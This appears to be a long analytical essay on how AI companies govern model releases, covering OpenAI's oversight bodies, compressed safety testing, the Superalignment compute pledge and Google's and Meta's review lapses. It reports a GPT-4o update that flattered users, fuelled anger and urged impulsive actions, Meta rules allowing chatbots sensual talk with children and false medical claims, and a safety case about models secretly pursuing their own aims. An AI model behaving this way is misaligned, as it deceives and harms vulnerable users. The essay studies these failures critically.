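OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 gives the company's Safety Advisory Group an advisory role. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, is responsible for "making all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. The leadership can also decide without the group's participation, since the group cannot "filibuster". This rule prevents the group from blocking a release by never finishing its review, but it also allows a release that the group has not reviewed.

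The group depends on the leadership it advises, which appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The leadership also provides the resources for carrying out the framework. A member who recommends against a launch therefore needs the goodwill of the same leaders to be reappointed. Short terms do bring in new people, which is the reason OpenAI gives for them, but a single three-year term without reappointment could do the same.

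The group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and it approves the threat models (descriptions of how a capability could lead to severe harm). For a release, it can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. Under the framework, its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

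At the Critical level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development", apparently without anyone having to object, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The leadership decides, on the group's advice, whether the safeguards are good enough, so when OpenAI put Astra at that level, the halt was only as strong as that judgement. An automatic halt is still worth having because somebody has to write a standard before work resumes.

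OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. An investigator could learn much from these records. But the decision-making rules do not require anyone to tell the directors when leadership rejects a recommendation, so although the directors may demand reports, they may not know to ask.

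### The Safety and Security Committee

The board's Safety and Security Committee has much more power on paper. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. A year later, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by its nonprofit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, made the committee part of their terms for the restructuring.

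The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the committee authority to require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This covers ambiguous cases that a threshold misses, such as a model that passes every test but behaves in a way that worries the testers. OpenAI must also notify the Attorney General before making any material change to the committee's authority.

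The memorandum also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security. It is unclear how this fits with the *Preparedness Framework*, under which the leadership decides and the board "may reverse a decision". An approval right suggests that the committee must agree before a launch, rather than reverse the decision afterwards, when a model may already have users. The memorandum describes the right as consistent with existing practice, and in May 2026 the *Frontier Governance Framework* still referred readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of deployment decisions. The contract between the nonprofit and the corporation, which OpenAI had to give the Attorney General, may resolve this.

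On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders. This rule is unusual and valuable, but it does not decide many cases by itself. A director who wants to launch can appeal to the mission by arguing that a delay deprives sick people of a useful tool.

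The committee's independence rests heavily on Kolter. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, though he may attend all of the corporation's board meetings and receives the information its directors get. The committee's other three members also sat on OpenAI's board (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, saw the committee's power to halt deployments as a "silver lining". But he pointed out that the nonprofit's power to dismiss the corporation's directors meant less while the two boards were identical except for Kolter, since directors would have to dismiss themselves (Obsolete, *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*).

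The attorneys general partly addressed this by requiring the nonprofit to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not serve on the corporation's board, including the committee's chair (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). A second such director gives Kolter a colleague without the same divided duty, but not a majority.

Kolter described the committee's power more mildly than the memorandum does, telling O'Brien that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had imposed its values on the business. He may be right, but a committee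 that worked entirely in private would also leave no public evidence. OpenAI held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but this does not prove that the committee ordered the delay.

OpenAI could answer Weissman without revealing technical secrets by publishing each year how many releases the committee examined, delayed and stopped. It has promised annual public reports on its mission. Not for Private Gain (2026), the campaign that opposed the restructuring, has set out what the first report should contain so that the public and the attorneys general can judge OpenAI's progress.

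Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy organisation that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. The memorandum partly addresses this by requiring the corporation to lend the nonprofit the employees and services it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about the amount, the nonprofit's board decides. Borrowed employees return to the corporation afterwards, though, so the committee would still benefit from hiring a few people of its own.

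The new version of the framework that OpenAI promised in August 2026 may change these rules, but the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November did not include it.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large developers' 2025 frameworks divide the same powers differently. Companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so anyone judging a particular release needs the version that was in force at the time.

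Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 gave decisions about thresholds and deployment to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving training and deployment decisions. Before going ahead with important decisions, they had to share them with the directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Requiring two people to decide is better than relying on one, but Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, was also a founder and the chief science officer. That gave him high standing, which the bank study suggests is useful, but made him less independent of the company's commercial success.

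Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 used the signature rule. Once a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, general release had to wait until a corporate governance body, such as an internal council on safety and responsibility, found its safety case adequate. Six external reviewers spent about three months on Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praised the company for publishing the argument but could not establish whether it had played a part in the deployment decision or was only exploratory research.

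Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, the company would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical-risk one. Senior leaders made these decisions after a review by staff from several disciplines. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so Meta's directors can't reliably overrule him. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 described plans to make named people responsible for particular risks and mentioned temporarily shutting down a system in response to an imminent threat.

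| Company and document | Who advises | Who decides | Who can halt | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 and memorandum of October 2025 | Safety Advisory Group, which the leadership appoints | Chief executive or a designated person | Leadership, the board, and the Safety and Security Committee | The rules, test results and reasons for major releases, but not the committee's proceedings |
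| Anthropic, policy of May 2025 (since replaced) | Internal teams and, for some decisions, outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people, by withholding approval | The policy and summaries of its capability and safeguard reports |
| Google DeepMind, framework of February 2025 | Safety and research staff, who prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body | The same body, by finding the safety case inadequate | The framework, model cards and some safety research |
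| Meta, framework of February 2025 | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Senior leaders | Senior leaders, with set consequences for high and critical risk | The framework, with its risk levels and their consequences |
| xAI, framework of August 2025 | People responsible for particular risks | Company management | Company management, including by a temporary shutdown | The framework and model cards |

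In most rows of the table, the people who decide on a release are also the ones who can halt it. OpenAI's committee is the clearest exception, so it matters a lot whether the committee has ever used its power.

### Leaving the last word with the chief executive

Someone has to make the final decision on a release, and the chief executive is the natural choice. She can weigh a safety finding against everything else the company knows, and the directors can dismiss her if she chooses badly. When several people each hold a veto, each can assume that another will use it. Someone also needs to be able to overrule the safety team when it wrongly stops a release.

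In June 2006, for example, NASA's head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching the second shuttle flight after Columbia because foam might still come off parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them. He reasoned that the astronauts could shelter in the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that further delay would crowd the later flights. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because they accepted that the crew could shelter there. The shuttle flew in July and returned safely.

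The safe return does not prove Griffin was right, since NASA also had many safe returns before Columbia. But he knew about the objections and gave reasons, and anyone could examine the decision later. This is much better than a process in which the objections never reach him.

An AI company's chief executive is less well placed than Griffin was to do the same. He had no financial stake in the shuttle, whereas her wealth and reputation may depend on the release, and strangers bear most of the harm if it goes wrong. She may also control what the directors hear. At OpenAI, directors learned of missing approvals from documents they had asked for or from a chance remark.

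The best reply to the case for the chief executive is therefore to let her decide in ordinary cases, but not let her control who knows about the decision. She would have to write down the finding she is rejecting and her reasons. The head of safety would send this record to the directors' committee, and the launch would wait two working days so that the committee could intervene. For a model that could help kill many people, the committee would have to approve the release in advance.

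Directors are part-time and usually know less about the model than the staff do, so they may defer to the chief executive. Even then, she would have to explain herself in writing to people who can dismiss her, and a weak reason is harder to write down than to give in a meeting. If the chief executive controls the votes, the directors can't provide this check. Only a regulator, a court or a contract with an outside body could.

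## Giving safety review enough time, staff and computing power

The authority to stop a release is of little use to reviewers who can't find out what is wrong with the model. Finding out takes days of testing, people who can interpret the results, and chips to run the tests on. A company can therefore bypass its safety team without reducing the team's authority, by setting the launch date first and leaving too little time for testing.

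Review comes near the end of a model's development, so earlier delays leave less time for it. Suppose a company plans three weeks of review before a launch on 1 June, and training overruns by two weeks. If the launch date doesn't move, the review gets one week, although nobody decided to shorten it. On 31 May the head of safety has half her results, and nothing in them is alarming. She can refuse to approve the launch, but she would be delaying something customers expect with no evidence of danger to justify it, so she will probably approve it.

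### GPT‑4o's week of testing

OpenAI's launch of GPT‑4o, a new model for ChatGPT, in May 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its new *Preparedness Framework*. Three people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry the tests for catastrophic risks because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. Testers fitted the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

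Lindsey Held, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had tested the model extensively, inside and outside the company, and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She also said the company would allow more time in future.

A member of the preparedness team, who spoke anonymously, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". Afterwards, he said, the team concluded, "Let's not do it again." He had expected the time pressure, and in April he and the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested. The team held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and had human evaluators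 ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Everyone agrees that the tests took a week, and nobody claims that the team skipped them. The dry runs made that week more productive than its length suggests, and the fallback plan meant that a bad result could change what the company shipped without cancelling the launch. But the plan only worked if somebody recognised a bad result in time, and the group judging the results had less time than it should have had. The company might well have switched to the fallback if the tests had shown a clear danger, but an ambiguous result would have needed a second round of tests and been much harder to deal with before the launch.

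The party is weaker evidence than it looks, because employees expected the model to pass and companies plan events ahead. It does suggest that the leaders considered the date settled. None of the employees the Post quoted named a danger that the week of testing missed.

William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned from OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT‑4o tests, so his remark is evidence only of earlier pressure. OpenAI postponed GPT‑4o's voice feature to the autumn for more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* treats the delay as another sign of haste. Delaying a feature is also a sensible way to handle an unfinished review, because the company can launch the parts it has tested and hold back the rest.

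### The pace since then

Outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI kept its promise of more time for safety review, but later reports suggested that the time had shrunk. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation can justify a shorter review, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But it only speeds up existing tests, and a new model may be dangerous in ways that nobody has written a test for. It would help to know how many hours people spent reading the answers and following up the strange ones.

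In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. That is an average of at least one launch every three and a half months. He resigned and explained why in an essay that The Atlantic published on 3 October 2026. He wrote that as OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next", it fails to take the care he believes is needed.

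Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. He argued that it will fail once AI systems act on their own, and gave the Hugging Face incident as an example. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he wants AI companies to resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, where redundant systems keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He does not think new laws alone would be enough.

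An OpenAI spokesperson answered that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company had done both in the preceding weeks, but Robinson was criticising the care taken in ordinary launches, so he and the spokesperson may both be right. His criticism is one person's judgement, and the press accounts of his essay contain no hours or dates that an outsider could check. But he oversaw 12 safety reports, so he was well placed to notice what the reviewers had left undone.

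There is a good case for iterative deployment, because real users find faults that no tester would think of. But it moves part of the review to the weeks after launch, which also need staff. If the reviewers are busy with the next model, nobody has time to investigate complaints about the one just released.

### The 20 per cent pledge

Safety teams also need computing power, because testing a large model requires running it many times and research on controlling models often requires training some. Safety researchers therefore compete with product teams for the same chips.

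In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. For this work, OpenAI pledged computing power, or compute, amounting to "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to that, though he did not give an exact share. His half-dozen sources knew the team's work but spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

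OpenAI allocated computing power every quarter, and researchers could ask for more between allocations. Kahn's sources said that higher-ups routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. The team published research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas.

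Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped working at the company. Another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share, so no one could do this after he stopped working there.

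Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on the schedule it had promised. One source said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet fallen behind when it dissolved the team after ten months.

The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If a company made the same pledge, gave its safety team 5% of the original amount each year, and doubled its total computing power every year, the team's share of the total would be 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second, 1.25% in the third and about 0.6% in the fourth. The company would have kept its promise, although most people who heard "20%" would have expected far more. The pledge's wording doesn't explain why OpenAI kept refusing the team's requests for more computing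 power.

Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold the team into its broader research. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman.

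OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, publicly answered Leike by promising "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, reported the company's explanation that it had moved the researchers into its wider research arm rather than keep them isolated. Despite the headline, Holmes wrote that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

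Once the Superalignment team was gone, it became much harder to check whether its work was getting the promised computing power. The team studied future systems and did not review releases, so its end did not directly weaken release review.

A company that pledges computing power to safety work should state the amount in chip-hours per quarter so that people can check it. It should also say who may refuse requests for more, and send the directors a list of the refusals. Release reviews need their own reserve of computing power, because reviewers lose testing time when they have to wait for chips.

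### What practitioners report

Researchers have found similar shortages at companies other than OpenAI, which has had more press coverage than most. For their August 2026 review, Deng and colleagues read 161 studies of people who do "responsible AI" work in industry, a term that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. The studies appeared between 2019 and August 2025. Most relied on interviews, and the interview studies had 27 participants on average.

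More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave safety work a lower priority than other AI development. Many described severely understaffed teams, and engineers with the right skills usually went to product work first. Practitioners linked the understaffing to burnout. Product teams often set reviewers' deadlines and budgets, which left time for only superficial checks. Leaders often resisted proposals for safety work that would cost money or delay a launch. These problems were worse at startups. Studies from 2024 and 2025 reported more dedicated safety jobs, but product development still had far more people.

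The review is good evidence that complaints about shortages are common, but weaker evidence of how large the shortages are, because most of the studies recorded practitioners' accounts of their own work, and people in most departments would like more staff. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, so the review can't show how many more faults a larger team would find. It is useful for getting funding, because practitioners said that leaders were more willing to pay when a customer had asked for the work or a regulation required it.

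Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked closely with it. Red teamers attack a system to find out how it fails. The participants worked at technology companies, outside testing firms and universities, or on government projects, and more than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers held two pilot interviews and then 15 more, which averaged 46 minutes, and sorted the answers into themes.

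Eleven participants said red teaming came after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, fixing a serious flaw meant expensive rework, and some managers preferred not to hear about one. One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the blue team should win because that would avoid trouble later. Another tester's team got into the internal systems of a weather prediction product and paused its sensors. Managers first thought the team's fake disaster reports might be useful for social media promotion, but later ordered the attacks to stop.

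The red teams were also small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A participant from an e-commerce company said the leading firms gave security work more chips and staff, while firms trying to catch up cared mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users. Most companies gave no formal psychological support to people who spent their days looking at violent or pornographic output. Some men on one team left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the pornographic material to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Staffing plans for this kind of testing have to allow for rest and turnover.

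The interviews show how a late review goes wrong. If testers find a problem late, fixing it costs more than it would have earlier, so delaying the tests saves no money. But seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, and few of the participants had jobs like those of the safety staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Reorganisations also use up time. Ren and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Ali and colleagues that moving teams around destroyed institutional memory and important working relationships. After a reorganisation, a reviewer who could settle a question in ten minutes when she knew which engineer to call may need a day to find out who is responsible. A company that moves its safety staff should therefore expect slower reviews for a while and allow for them in its launch dates.

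### Twenty-five launches a week

A safety team can quickly run out of hours. In a hypothetical team, five reviewers each have 30 hours a week for reviews, or 150 hours in total. If product teams submit 25 launches a week and each needs a 6-hour review, the reviews take up all 150 hours.

The product teams then start submitting 50 launches a week, which is plausible now that AI writes much of their code. Full reviews would take 300 hours a week, but the team still has only 150. Either the team cuts each review from 6 hours to 3, or the queue grows by 25 launches every week.

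| Launches submitted per week | Hours needed at 6 hours each | Hours per review if no launch waits | Launches waiting after four weeks if reviews stay at 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 25 | 150 | 6 | 0 |
| 30 | 180 | 5 | 20 |
| 50 | 300 | 3 | 100 |

At 50 launches a week, a product team that submits a launch after four weeks has 100 others ahead of it and waits about four more weeks. After ten weeks, the wait is ten weeks. Product managers will notice these delays and complain. Hardly anyone will complain about the 3-hour review, because every launch still gets one and the number of completed reviews doubles. A manager who sees only that number will think the safety team has become more productive.

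The three lost hours will probably come mostly from open-ended work, such as finding out why the model gave one strange answer, because reviewers still have to set up the model and run the standard tests. Open-ended work is often how reviewers find new problems.

Five reviewers are too few even if launches average 25 a week. In a week with 20 launches, 30 reviewer hours go unused and can't be saved for later. If 30 launches arrive the following week, five have to wait. Five also have to wait if one reviewer is sick during a week with 25 launches. Six reviewers would have 180 hours a week, which leaves some room for busy weeks and illness.

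At 50 launches a week, the company could double the team to ten reviewers. Alternatively, the existing five could spend one hour on each of the 40 simplest launches, which would leave 110 hours for the other ten launches, or 11 hours each. The riskiest launches would then get almost twice as much review time as before. This works only if the reviewers can tell which launches are simple, so they should occasionally give one of the 40 a full review to see what the short check missed.

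### Setting the date after the review

A company should set a minimum review time for each kind of launch before anyone proposes a launch date. The minimum has to cover running the slowest essential test, interpreting the results, fixing a fault, and testing the fix. If the tests take six working days, the analysis two, and the fix and retest four, the minimum is 12. Companies are tempted to leave out the last four days, which means assuming that the model will pass.

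People may start to treat the minimum review time as normal, even for an unusual model that needs longer, so reviewers should be able to extend a review if they give a reason. Only someone with the authority to overrule the safety team should be able to shorten it, and she should have to record which tests she is dropping.

The minimum review period should start when the reviewers have the final version of the model, with the tools customers will get and enough computing power to test it. Otherwise a product team can hand over an unfinished model on time and replace it the day before launch. Work on earlier versions is still useful, as OpenAI's dry runs for GPT‑4o were, but it should not count towards this period.

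If the product team changes the model during the review, the review period starts again unless the reviewers decide a partial retest is enough. Applying this rule too strictly would discourage engineers from making late repairs, including ones that make the model safer. A fix the reviewers asked for should add only the time needed to test it.

The launch date then has to move back a day for every day the final version is late. This is easier if the company announces only a season, or nothing at all, until the review ends. If it must keep the date, it can prepare a fallback, as OpenAI did, and launch an older version that has already passed review. An urgent repair to a model that is already harming people should go out at once and be reviewed straight afterwards.

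Delaying a launch can lose a company customers, and sometimes an executive will have good reason to keep the date, which she can do with a recorded override. The quickest way for someone inside a company to check whether reviews get enough time is to compare the planned and actual dates of its last ten launches with the dates on which reviewers received the final versions. If the models often reached reviewers late but always launched on time, the reviews were shortened to keep the launch dates.

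## Weighing safety findings against product results

Reviewers can have enough time, run every planned test, report to the right people, and still lose the argument about a launch. One reason is that the two sides bring different kinds of evidence. A product manager can show that users came back 2 per cent more often, while a tester may only be able to say that the model's answers bothered her. If the company has no rule for comparing the two, the product manager tends to win, because a decision based on a number is easier to defend afterwards.

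### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how the update had passed the company's review. The account is unusually detailed and mostly reflects badly on OpenAI, which makes it more believable.

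The problem began in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, the developer scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably rewarded agreement. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

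OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual review:

| Evidence | Form | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which need no users | Scores on sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Tests that could block a launch, mostly for harm by a malicious user | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
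| Expert testers | Impressions after long sessions with the model | Some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process | None |

The last row is surprising because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related subjects, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release review did not yet include their work. OpenAI did test for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, though it used those results more to track progress than to block launches. The review could therefore block a model that helped criminals, but it did not measure whether a model harmed ordinary users by agreeing with them.

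OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold an update that had scored well "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". The company launched the update because users in the test had liked the model, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers.

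That is easier to see afterwards. Experienced testers may feel that something is off about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and OpenAI has not said how often this happens. Launching despite their objections is reasonable if they object to four updates out of five, but not if they rarely object. Nobody can properly judge the decision without a record of the testers' past objections, and the managers may not have had one either.

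OpenAI reacted quickly once the model was out. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours. By then many people had used the new one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

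OpenAI also promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block one. It would block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when an A/B test looked good. It was adding tests for sycophancy and planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models early. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. The promise to block launches on testers' judgement is the most important because it deals directly with what went wrong. But OpenAI did not say who would block a launch or what would happen if testers disagreed.

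### What staff had said and what happened to users

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Staff called the April version HH. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Daily and weekly return rates had become important measures for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update.

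The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH before the launch. One member told the newspaper that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is milder. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true. The team may have discussed sycophancy while the summary that reached the managers mentioned only tone. In that case the company needed a better way of recording objections. If the managers read the word "sycophancy" and launched anyway, they had been warned of a specific fault that OpenAI's rules discouraged, and their decision is harder to excuse. Neither account names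 the person who decided to launch.

OpenAI made a similar trade in the rollback. It restored GG, a version from late March that it already knew had a milder form of the same fault. Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. But GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

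The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can't explain most of these cases. One of the dead, a California teenager named Adam Raine, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before HH was released. Journalists' case histories can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway, but they do show that the harm was not limited to the days HH was in use. OpenAI was poorly placed to notice it because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and had not yet begun to search conversations for signs of distress.

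After Raine's parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said the company looked at whether people returned because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is a fair reason to measure return rates, but a high rate can also be a bad sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that the use harmed them, since unhappy people may use a chatbot more, but it is a reason not to count every extra visit as a benefit.

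An A/B test would also have trouble detecting harm to a small minority. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in a test of 100,000. If the new version made all 70 worse, the average rating would barely change. If they also started talking to the chatbot every day, the return rate would rise slightly, and the product team would report that as an improvement.

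OpenAI has since given up some popularity for safety. GPT‑5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". The memo he linked to included a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company can reasonably set such a target, but its safety team then needs an equally definite safety limit.

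### Google's Bard and the missing conclusion

Sometimes a safety finding changes before it reaches the people who decide. Before Google opened Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, to the public in March 2023, it asked staff to try it. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and 18 current and former employees, describes staff warnings. One employee wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. Another asked colleagues not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed.

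Members of a team under Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. She replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and sent the resulting analysis to senior product, research and business leaders, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

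If the senior leaders read that the reviewers considered Bard unready, they overrode the advice, which they were entitled to do. But if they received only a list of risks, they may never have learned what the reviewers concluded. Every new product has risks, so an executive can't tell from a longer list that the reviewers considered the product unready. Gennai could have weakened the evaluation even while adding several risks to it. A company can prevent this by sending decision-makers the reviewers' conclusion in the reviewers' own words, with the manager's disagreement attached.

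Google had already started to relax its standard. It scored products in several categories to decide whether they were ready for release. In December 2022, after Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, Gennai told a meeting that child safety still had to reach 100 per cent. But she suggested that 80 or 85 per cent, instead of 99, might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

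The 99 per cent threshold may have been too strict for an early product. Gennai also told the reviewers this openly, which is better than lowering the threshold quietly. But the reason she gave was the need to release products faster, not new evidence that bias did less harm than Google had thought. When a company changes a threshold, an investigator should ask whether it had new evidence about the harm or only wanted to release sooner.

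### The rules that Meta's reviewers approved

The approved standard can also be bad from the start. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal chatbot rules, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which ran to more than 200 pages. They told staff and contractors which answers to treat as acceptable when building and training the products. According to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carried the Reuters report, the rules allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, give false medical information, and argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules.

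Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a spokesperson, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which prohibited sexualised content involving minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to share the new version. Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, called the episode "inexplicable" even if the passage was an error. Later that month Meta restricted teenagers to chatbots focused on education and creativity, a restriction that another spokesperson described as "interim changes", according to The Decoder (2025).

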